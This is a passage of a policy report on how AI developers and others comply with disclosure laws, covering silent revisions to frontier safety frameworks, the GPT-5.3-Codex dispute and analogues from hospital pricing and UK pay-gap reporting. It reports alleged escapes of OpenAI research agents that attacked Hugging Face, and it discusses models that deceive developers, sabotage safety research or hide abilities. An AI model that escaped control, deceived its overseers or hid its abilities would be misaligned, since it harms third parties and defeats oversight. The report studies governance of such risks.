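Both sets of rules allow developers to revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, asked how much a reader would learn about a revision from the developer's own account of it. Zhu collected the public versions of the same 12 companies' frameworks. Seven of the companies had published more than one version, which gave 12 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across those pairs.

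Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, who had to act, what triggered the commitment, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Rewording that kept the meaning did not count. Zhu then checked whether each material change appeared in the company's changelog, announcement or redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit).

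| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and stated this in its changelog |
| Partially announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every 12, but its changelog mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule |
| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and did not mention the change |

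The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent and the lenient rate does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 shows how the rates are calculated. Zhu traced it separately from the main 12 because Anthropic had published a redline of it. Of 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five of these material changes, so both rates are 0 / 5 = 0%.

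Zhu then used only Anthropic's changelog and its entry in the policy's version history. A reader could have identified three of the five changes from these. Anthropic had mentioned the fourth, about how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but had not said whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. It had not mentioned the fifth, which affected when a risk report must cover a model used only internally. Without the redline, the strict rate would be (1 + 1) / 5 = 40% and the lenient rate 1 / 5 = 20%.

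A redline scores 0% almost by definition because it shows every edit, but the reader still has to work out which edits matter. Six of the 15 marked passages in this one were editorial changes, such as a new date.

### How much went unannounced

Eight of the 12 main pairs came with some account of what had changed. The other four were all from xAI, which published none. In the eight revisions, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which the companies had announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and unmentioned changes, is 252 / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only unmentioned changes, is 118 / 392, or 30%.

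| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

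Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its safety framework, but a reader could fully identify only 28 of the 86 material changes. Stelling and colleagues had praised this revision as an example of open reasoning. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally but did not list everything else it had changed. For example, it did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

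The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If a company rewrites a section containing three commitments and describes the change only in general terms, Zhu may count three partially announced changes. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

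### Whether the frameworks became weaker

Across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 230 include changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, which Zhu counted as weakening it. Without these, the share is 70%.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. With those included, about 48% of all material changes were weakenings, removals or relocations, slightly fewer than the new and strengthened commitments combined. Counting changes also ignores their importance, so a company that added ten minor reporting duties but dropped a promise to stop training a dangerous model would appear to have made progress.

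Companies mentioned weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but tended to be vaguer about the weakenings. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Google DeepMind, for example, had described one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu considers the overall pattern typical of organisations that advertise what they add and say little about what they loosen, but does not claim that anyone hid changes deliberately. The evidence for the difference is weaker than the *p*-value of 0.022 suggests, because the test treats changes in the same revision as independent.

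### How reliable the coding is

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and checked 45 of the rest. Further runs of the same model gave different answers for some rows, so Zhu re-examined 249 rows and had new instances of the model recode them without access to the earlier answers.

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and had also designed the rules and formed the hypothesis. Agreement among several versions of Claude suggests that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but the versions could all share the same misreading. Claude's developer is also one of the companies in the study. The rates for its two revisions are not unusually low, but that does not replace an independent human check.

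The lenient rate depends more on coding decisions than the strict rate does. It fell from 53% to 30% after the re-examination, mostly because Zhu moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and obtained strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that companies left about half or more of their material changes unclear, but how many they failed to mention at all is less certain.

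### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The European code requires signatories to record how and why their frameworks changed and to send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

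Neither rule clearly requires developers to list every commitment they change, so the 64% is not a rate of non-compliance. The justification required by SB 53 explains why a developer revised its framework, and a company can provide that without identifying every revision. SB 53 also does not define "material modification", and it applies the term to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu judged each commitment separately.

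The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. With so few revisions, the difference is weak evidence about the law's effect. There was also no strong reason to expect the rate to fall, since the law did not require the missing information.

It is not always clear which document the duty covers. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework. If a company uses such a document to comply with SB 53, the law may not require it to keep promises that appear only in its older framework, or to justify changing them.

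Readers can compare two versions of a framework with free software, but only if they can get both. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against the texts. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to keep old versions online.

In Zhu's data, the clearest sign of a possible breach concerns xAI. The company made 44 material changes between the December 2025 and June 2026 versions of its safety framework, after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found no published account of them. If xAI relies on this framework to comply with the law and the changes amounted to a material modification, it should have published a justification by the end of July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published a justification that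 Zhu did not find.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers a model at that level capable enough to help cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have adopted these safeguards before the release. OpenAI replied that it did not need them and was confident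 it had complied with SB 53.

The dispute turns on what the framework treats as the trigger for these safeguards.

| Reading | What triggers the extra safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's | High cybersecurity capability | Yes |
| OpenAI's | High cybersecurity capability together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods | Only if it also had long-range autonomy |

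OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model, writing that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified it before releasing the model.

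Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group supported the conclusion that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

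SB 53 does not settle how a court should treat an ambiguous promise. It makes an exception for false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could still argue that it had followed the framework as it reasonably understood it. But OpenAI wrote the text, and developers would have an incentive to write unclear promises if they could always choose the most convenient meaning later.

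The clarification is also the kind of change Zhu's method could miss. If a developer uses a model's safety report to narrow a commitment in its framework, the framework's text stays the same, so comparing its versions will not show the change. The developer must justify the new reading within 30 days only if it amounts to a material modification, not if it only explains what the text already meant.

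### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Its public dealings with OpenAI have instead concerned a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's office announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

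California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it controlled such tests. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

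Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 public. If so, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents, and reading or scoring OpenAI's framework could not have revealed the rest. In August, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring.

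The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, whereas SB 53 itself provides only for penalties.

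The attack may also fit SB 53 poorly. Most of the law's definitions of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, such as $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face reported that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Many of the 80 incidents may therefore not have been reportable under SB 53. The state could still argue that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. It might be able to do so in the present case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

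## Which features of the laws went with non-compliance

The AI laws that researchers have studied differ in at least six ways that could affect compliance, including who checks for violations and what the penalties are.

| Duty | Who first decides whether it applies | Central register | Who looks for violations | Maximum penalty | Does the bound party hold the data? | Fixed format | Compliance found |
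|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: bias audits | Employer | No | City agency, mostly after complaints | $1,500 per violation | Often not, because the vendor does | No | 18 of 391 employers posted one; number in scope unknown |
| GDPR: impact assessments | Organisation | No | National regulators | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Usually | No | Unknown |
| GDPR: explanations on request | Organisation | No | The person who asks, then the regulator | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Not if it bought the score | No | 4 of 26 insurers explained the effect of a factor; duty uncertain |
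| EU AI Act: training-data summaries | Developer | Unofficial list only | AI Office, since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes | Yes | About 63% of models |
| SB 53: safety frameworks | Developer | No | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yes | Ten topics, no template | No rate; one public allegation |
| US federal AI inventories, 2022 | Agency | Yes | No routine check | None | Spread across offices | Partly | 26 of 49 agencies with known AI uses |
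| Australian transparency statements, 2025 | Agency and the DTA | Not at first | No routine check | None | Mostly | No | 45% to 100%, depending on the denominator |
| UK algorithmic records | Public body, for each tool | Yes | Government, when a team asks for money | None, but a condition of funding | Spread across teams | Yes | 100% of tools that departments had identified; others unknown |

### Deciding for oneself whether the law applies

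Under every law in the table, the organisation first decides for itself whether it has a duty. It has an incentive to decide that it doesn't, and usually nobody questions the decision. The laws differ in how much room they leave to argue that no duty applies. New York's leaves a lot, and 23 of the 26 employers that completed the survey in *Null Compliance* said the law did not apply to them. Some European insurers denied that they had made an automated decision.

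When a law's scope is uncertain, employers may also publish fewer documents without breaking the law, because they may drop a tool or change how they use it so that the law no longer applies. The New York figures therefore fit the idea that letting employers judge whether the law covers them causes violations, but the figures would look much the same if this only made violations harder to see.

A clear scope did not guarantee compliance either. The 45 instructions from the White House and Congress clearly applied to American government agencies, yet Lawrence and colleagues could verify only 12 as carried out. OpenAI and Google had little basis for arguing that the AI Act did not cover their newest models, yet both published their training-data summaries months late.

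### Registers of documents and lists of who owes them

A central register could improve compliance by making gaps easy to notice, but only if the regulator also knows who should have filed. New York has neither a register nor a list of covered employers. Gerchick and colleagues found its bias audits in reports, slide presentations and web pages, scattered across the websites of employers, vendors and auditors.

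The British and American governments did have central collections, but these were also incomplete. The British register held about six records after more than two years, and nearly half of the American agencies with known AI uses had published no inventory in 2022. A register alone is therefore not enough. The British one began to fill after the government made the records mandatory and tied them to funding.

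### Who looks for violations

Enforcement that relies on complaints works only if the people affected can recognise a violation. This is probably a large part of why regulators in New York and Europe received so few complaints about automated decisions.

The most suggestive evidence that checks matter comes from the AI Act, where the number of published training-data summaries rose sharply around the time the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. But some organisations published without anyone checking, including four small AI developers and about 100 Australian public bodies.

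### The penalty and the cost of publishing

Laws with larger maximum fines did not consistently have better compliance. The GDPR allows far larger fines than New York's law, but many of the professionals who write impact assessments described superficial work. American government agencies face no fines, yet about half of those with known AI uses published an inventory. The AI Act's maximum fine was the same in January 2026 as in August, when many more summaries appeared.

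An organisation has more reason to care about the expected cost of a violation, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. It may also weigh this against the cost of obeying. Under Local Law 144, that cost can include a discrimination claim based on the published audit. Withholding the audit is cheaper if

*p* × *F* < *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of a fine for withholding it, *F* is the fine, *q* is how much publication raises the chance of a discrimination claim, and *L* is what the claim would cost.

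Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and argue that a claim can cost much more, though one case they cite cost less. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the first federal case about biased hiring software. Even a claim that costs less than the fine can deter an employer from publishing its audit if the fine is unlikely. Suppose, using invented percentages, that publishing raises the chance of a $365,000 settlement by two percentage points, for an expected cost of $7,300. If the employer sees a 1% chance of the maximum fine, withholding the audit has an expected cost of $5,475 and is cheaper. At a 5% chance, the expected fine is $27,375 and publishing is cheaper. The city does not appear to have fined anyone in 2026, so employers may well consider a fine unlikely.

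The iTutorGroup case is an imperfect guide because the software in that case automatically rejected older applicants, and the city's audits do not cover age. A claim on behalf of many applicants could cost far more. *Null Compliance* also points out that in 2024 no federal agency had offered employers a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to use a published audit against them. Even an employer with a good result, a ratio above 0.8, can still be sued. Some employers may therefore decide not to commission an audit, to avoid creating evidence.

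Auditors have described clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private, which supports this explanation. But it can't explain all the non-compliance, because many employers and vendors published unfavourable figures anyway, and American agencies left out AI uses that would have given nobody an obvious legal claim.

### Missing data and fixed formats

An employer may be unable to comply if its software vendor holds the records and refuses to share them. Auditors in New York described such refusals. But vendors can make compliance easier by supplying a finished audit, as they did for some employers in *Null Compliance*. Clients who paid for an audit and withheld it evidently had the data they needed, as did the AI developers that published late summaries of their own training data.

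Fixed formats did not always lead to prompt or widespread publication, though they should make documents easier to write and leave less doubt about what they must contain. In Europe, several large developers published late despite having an official template, and Britain's recording standard attracted few records while it was voluntary. The European template was more useful to people checking the documents, because it let Blankvoort and colleagues test each summary item by item.

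### Why "predicted" is too strong a word

The evidence is too limited to say that any of these features predicted non-compliance under the AI laws. The table has only eight rows, and several come from the same law or the same kind of government policy. With six features to compare, many explanations could fit eight results equally well.

The features also occur together in the same law. Local Law 144 has a debatable scope, no register, enforcement by complaint, modest fines, data held by vendors and no fixed format. If compliance is low, one or more of these could be the reason. No researcher varied one feature while holding the others fixed. The start of enforcement under the AI Act comes closest to such a test, but different people counted the summaries before and after it, and enforcement began on the same date for all developers, so there was no comparison group.

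The results in the last column also measure different things, such as a posted bias audit, an insurer's explanation or a training-data summary, and a law can do well on one measure and badly on another. Li and colleagues reviewed nearly three decades of research on European data protection law and sorted the evidence into four groups: perception, effect, impact and clarity. They argue that a law's effectiveness involves more than compliance figures.

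### Raising the fines for American hospitals

Disclosure laws outside AI offer better tests, because in some of them the regulator knew whom the duty covered and then changed how it enforced it. Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to publish their prices, including the prices they negotiate with each insurer. They must post a complete file that computers can read and a simpler list for patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, enforces the rule. In 2021 the maximum fine was $300 a day for every hospital. In 2022 CMS tied it to the number of beds:

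| Hospital size | Daily fine in 2021 | Daily fine in 2022 | Fine for all of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 beds or fewer | $300 | $300 | $109,500 |
| 100 beds | $300 | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| 550 beds or more | $300 | $5,500 | $2,007,500 |

In *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, Kong and Ji (2023) checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again in December 2022. Two team members verified each result. They counted a hospital as compliant if it had posted a file with prices negotiated with private insurers. The compliance rate rose from 70.4% to 87.7%.

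Larger hospitals might have improved faster for other reasons, such as better computer systems. To separate these from the effect of fines, Kong and Ji used the fact that the fine rose with bed count only between 31 and 550 beds. If fines mattered, improvement should increase with size within that range but not below or above it. They found this pattern, but only 186 hospitals had more than 550 beds, so the evidence for that group is limited.

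A $500,000 increase in the annual fine raised compliance by an estimated 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.2). The average increase was about $401,000, which explains a little over two points, or only 13% of the improvement. Controlling for the number of beds nearly doubled the estimated effect but made it less precise. The larger estimate would raise the share explained to about a quarter.

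Enforcement may still account for much of the rest. Kong and Ji compared hospitals that faced different fines, so their estimate leaves out anything that affected all hospitals alike. In June 2022 CMS fined two hospitals a total of $1.2 million, which may have convinced others that it was serious about enforcement. Hospitals also had another year to prepare their files.

The 13% could be too low, because CMS announced the larger fines in November 2021, a month before the first check, and some hospitals may already have responded. It could also be too high, because another difference between large and small hospitals may explain part of it. When Kong and Ji ran their calculation on compliance levels in 2021, before the larger fines applied, they got an estimate about two-fifths as large as the main one, though it was not statistically significant.

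#### Complaints that people can make

CMS also relied heavily on complaints, giving priority to hospitals that the public had reported, according to *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals from 2021 to 2023. It took action against 1,287 of them (74%), usually by sending a warning with 90 days to fix the problem, and fined 14.

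The contrast with New York suggests that regulators who rely on complaints can find many violations when outsiders can see those violations. Anyone who visits a hospital's website and finds no prices has grounds for a complaint, because the rule covers nearly all hospitals. CMS also had enough capacity to act on what it learned. It started 851 of its actions in 2023, after hiring a contractor and installing a new computer system.

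#### Five rates for one rule

The 87.7% compliance rate depends on a lenient definition of compliance. *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), tested more of the rule's requirements and found that 37 of 100 hospitals had broken at least one. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports an even lower compliance rate from Patient Rights Advocate, a nonprofit that campaigns for open prices.

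| Date of check | Who checked | What counted as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Turquoise Health, a data company | Negotiated prices posted | 65% |
| November 2022 | CMS | Full compliance with both parts of the rule | 70% |
| December 2022 | Kong and Ji | Negotiated prices posted | 88% |
| January–March 2023 | HHS OIG | All the requirements tested | 54% |
| January 2024 | Patient Rights Advocate | Full compliance, by its own assessment | 34.5% |

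Definitions do not fully explain why the estimates differ, since Turquoise Health and Kong and Ji counted roughly the same thing two months apart. Kong and Ji suspect that low estimates often come from missed files. A researcher who finds a file can open it to verify it, but one who finds nothing may have missed it. The students who searched for bias audits in New York faced the same problem.

Some hospitals also seem to post prices where few people will find them, in the hope of avoiding a fine, a practice Kong and Ji call "quasi-compliance". CMS gave hospitals little reason to do better, because it checked whether files contained the required types of information but generally not whether the prices were complete or accurate. GAO reports that CMS had never fined a hospital for incomplete or inaccurate data. CMS made a standard file layout compulsory in July 2024, partly because its staff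 had been reviewing differently organised files by hand. All the rates in the table predate this change, so they can't show whether it improved compliance.

#### Unable or unwilling

Kong and Ji doubt that a lack of resources explains the remaining gaps, because 82% of hospitals with 30 beds or fewer had complied by the end of 2022. They think most of the hospitals that had not complied had financial or strategic reasons.

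The inspector general's sample gives more support to the idea that resources matter. Advisory Board (2024), a health care research firm, reports that 30 of the 100 hospitals belonged to the country's three largest hospital groups and the other 70 came from the remaining 5,504 hospitals. The auditors estimated that 2,711 of all 5,879 hospitals were breaking the rule, which fits only if three of the 30 hospitals in the large groups failed (10%) and 34 of the other 70 did (49%). A large group can prepare files for all its hospitals at once, but this also means the 30 hospitals may represent only three decisions about how to comply.

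Hao, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations*, followed 2,464 hospitals from early 2022 to autumn 2023. Those that served more disadvantaged patients complied less. Hospitals in the least racially inclusive group became compliant at a rate 25% higher than those in the most inclusive group. The researchers recommend technical help and targeted funding, and warn that fines could hurt hospitals that care for poorer patients.

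They also tested whether hospitals hid their prices because the prices were high. They could see the hidden prices because insurers must publish the same negotiated prices under a separate rule. For six of ten cancer operations, hospitals that complied charged significantly more than those that did not. Removing a prostate, for example, cost an average of $9,594 at compliant hospitals and $7,917 at the others.

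This result counts against the assumption that an organisation that publishes nothing must have worse figures than one that publishes. It does not show that New York employers publish bias audits whatever the results. A low impact ratio can be evidence that an employer broke the law, whereas a high price may embarrass a hospital but is not evidence of an illegal act. A hospital with low prices may also have a reason for secrecy, because other insurers could demand the same discount. In New York, nobody can check the unpublished audits against an independent source like the insurers' files.

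#### A much larger fine

Insurers that fail to publish their prices face a fine of $100 per customer per day. For an insurer with 100,000 customers, that is $10 million a day, compared with at most $5,500 for a hospital. *Understanding health care price variation* reports nearly full participation by insurers and attributes it to the fines. The comparison suggests that larger fines may improve compliance, but insurers and hospitals differ in other ways. The paper also reports that deliberate obscurity and a lack of standardisation have made the insurers' data hard to combine.

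Hospitals were still breaking the rule five years after it took effect. *CMS, HHS Demand that Hospitals Post Prices or Face Penalties* (Slater, 2026) reports that the government had notified more than 500 hospitals of violations after reviews that began in April 2026. Some of these notices may concern new requirements that CMS had just begun to enforce.

### Suspending enforcement of pay gap reporting in Britain

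British employers with at least 250 staff must each year report the difference between men's and women's pay on a public government website. The regulator's own entry, *The Commission for Equality and Human Rights*, shows the standard layout, including median hourly pay and the percentage of women in the highest-paid quarter.

This law has several features that New York's lacks. Its scope depends on an employer's headcount on a particular date, and employers report in a fixed format to a central register. They can calculate the figures from their own payroll data. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the duty and writes to employers that miss the deadline.

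On 24 March 2020, days before that year's deadline, the government and the EHRC suspended enforcement because of the pandemic. The other features stayed the same. The next year, the EHRC gave employers an extra six months before it began enforcing the duty. The compliance rates below come from the Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023), and the numbers of warnings come from a minister's answer to Parliament, *Equal Pay* (Caulfield, 2024).

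| Reporting year | Enforcement | Employers that reported | Warnings for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Normal | 99.3% | 1,456 |
| 2018–19 | Normal | 99.8% | 328 |
| 2019–20 | Suspended | 64.1% | 0 |
| 2020–21 | Delayed by six months | 97.5% | 1,369 |

The fall of nearly 36 percentage points is strong evidence that a register and a clear scope do not ensure compliance by themselves. It is weaker evidence about the exact effect of enforcement, because the pandemic also disrupted employers' work. But compliance almost recovered in the next reporting year, before the pandemic had ended, so many employers seem to have waited until someone would check. In *No improvement in median gender pay gap for 2020*, the personnel managers' association CIPD counted only 2,440 reports for 2020 and attributed the low number to the extension. CIPD's figure for 2018 was 10,833.

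Many employers also reported without any threat of enforcement. When the suspension began, 26% of those expected to report had already done so, according to the Government Equalities Office. The final figure was 64.1%, so about half of the remaining employers reported anyway, although some had probably finished their calculations before the suspension. By the end, 79.3% of public bodies had reported, compared with 61.1% of private and voluntary employers.

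#### High compliance without fines

An employer that fails to report its gender pay gap can face an unlimited fine after court action. According to EHRC's *Gender pay gap our enforcement action*, the earlier steps start with a warning and may lead to an investigation and a formal notice to comply. But the regulator has rarely gone beyond the warning. The law firm Lewis Silkin obtained its records for 2023 to 2025 and found 1,886 warnings but no investigations, court orders or fines. Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026) argues that the regulator may lack the legal power to enforce the duty, because the reporting rules are in separate regulations rather than the Equality Act itself.

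A warning was apparently enough for almost all the employers that received one. The regulator warned 625 employers in 2025, and by September it was highlighting only ten that had still not reported. If those ten were among the 625, more than 98% of the cases had ended with no step beyond the warning. EHRC's *Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25* then gave the reporting rate as 100%, after the last ten had submitted their figures or shown that they were out of scope.

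The 100% is the regulator's own figure, like the Australian DTA's claim about its 92 listed bodies, and the regulator can raise it by removing employers from the list. But a headcount threshold leaves less room for argument than Australia's policy does. More than 900 organisations outside the law's scope had also published their figures voluntarily by March 2022.

The Government Equalities Office partly credits its website, which it says encouraged employers to comply by attracting public interest. This is plausible, but the office built the site and had no comparison group. The website was also online in 2019–20, when more than a third of employers failed to report.

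Publication did have costs for employers. Research the office reviewed found that listed companies' share prices fell by about 0.35% over three days around the first deadline, but recovered within days. In another study, more than half of the women surveyed would have accepted 2.5% less pay to avoid an employer with a large gap. These costs deterred few employers from reporting when the regulator was pursuing late reports.

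The regulator has done much less to check whether the figures are true. It wrote to 30 employers about accuracy in 2024 and 42 in 2025, out of about 11,000 that report. Those totals are lower than the 100 such warnings that Caulfield told Parliament it had sent in each of the first two years, although Lewis Silkin presents the recent letters as a growing focus on accuracy.

### How far this evidence applies to AI laws

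The pay gap and hospital studies are the best evidence here that enforcement affects compliance, and they make it more plausible that the AI Act's enforcement date had a similar effect. They also suggest that regulators can sometimes raise compliance with few or no fines. CMS had fined only two hospitals when Kong and Ji checked a second time, and the EHRC had fined nobody in the years Lewis Silkin examined.

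Both regulators, however, knew which organisations had to comply. The EHRC can send a warning because an employer with 250 staff and no report is almost certainly in breach. New York's department could afford to send 600 letters, but it would not know which employers should get them. A higher fine would not help it identify them, and would give employers another reason to argue that their tools were out of scope.

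Some duties are also harder to meet than others. Pay gap reporting uses figures a company already has, and the Government Equalities Office estimates that it costs each company less than £500 a year. A bias audit needs an outside auditor and often a vendor's cooperation, and an AI safety evaluation can require specialist staff. A warning letter may be enough to make an employer upload payroll figures, but it may do little for an organisation that cannot obtain the data it needs or does not know how to do the work.

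## What the evidence implies for enforcing duties on frontier developers

A regulator of frontier developers would know which companies to warn. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Even if SB 53 and the RAISE Act covered three times as many, one official could check all their websites within days. Not knowing how many companies a law covers is therefore a minor problem here. It is harder to tell whether a known company has done what the law required.

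### Who can see a breach

| Duty | Who can see a breach | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and transparency reports | Anyone | Many EU training-data summaries appeared only around the start of enforcement |
| Follow the framework | The developer and its staff, or a regulator that inspects | New York City's agency found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 possible ones |
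| Report serious incidents | The developer, and the victim if there is one | California alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of more than 80 escapes by its agents |
| Assess the risks of internal use | The developer; the regulator sees a summary | Professionals described superficial and late data protection impact assessments |
| Do not punish whistleblowers | The employee | Complaints led to many cases against hospitals but hardly any over hiring software |

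Publication is the easiest duty to enforce. The British pay gap figures suggest that a warning letter is often enough, if a regulator sends one. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing owes no fine under the Act. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same gap. Both laws also require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Outsiders can't verify this, because a framework that staff reviewed and left unchanged looks the same as one they never reviewed.

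Outsiders mostly cannot see whether a developer follows its framework. Critics could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both a promise and an account of the release that seemed to conflict with it. A more secretive company would have been harder to challenge. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the California law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the EU's law, under which the AI Office can demand documents from any provider.

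An incident that a developer does not report may leave no trace outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face did have an outside victim, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so it may never start for a developer that monitors its models badly. New York's 72-hour deadline also starts once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting by postponing a formal finding, but the deadline still depends on what the developer notices.

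Both states' definitions also leave out most near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the definition in an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm but left out the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers. If a definition covered both near misses and deception, regulators would learn about dangerous failures before anyone was hurt. They would also receive more reports, and someone would have to sort the serious ones from the rest.

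### Models that only the developer uses

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, so a company that keeps a model for its own research has no report to publish. Instead, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that had assessed nothing might argue that it had nothing to summarise, but its framework must describe how it assesses such risks, and it must follow that framework.

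Developers must submit a summary every three months by default, but California lets them choose another "reasonable schedule" as long as they inform the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the state office has to agree to the change. A company that moved to yearly summaries could train a model, use it for months to build a successor and retire the first model before the state received any summary covering it.

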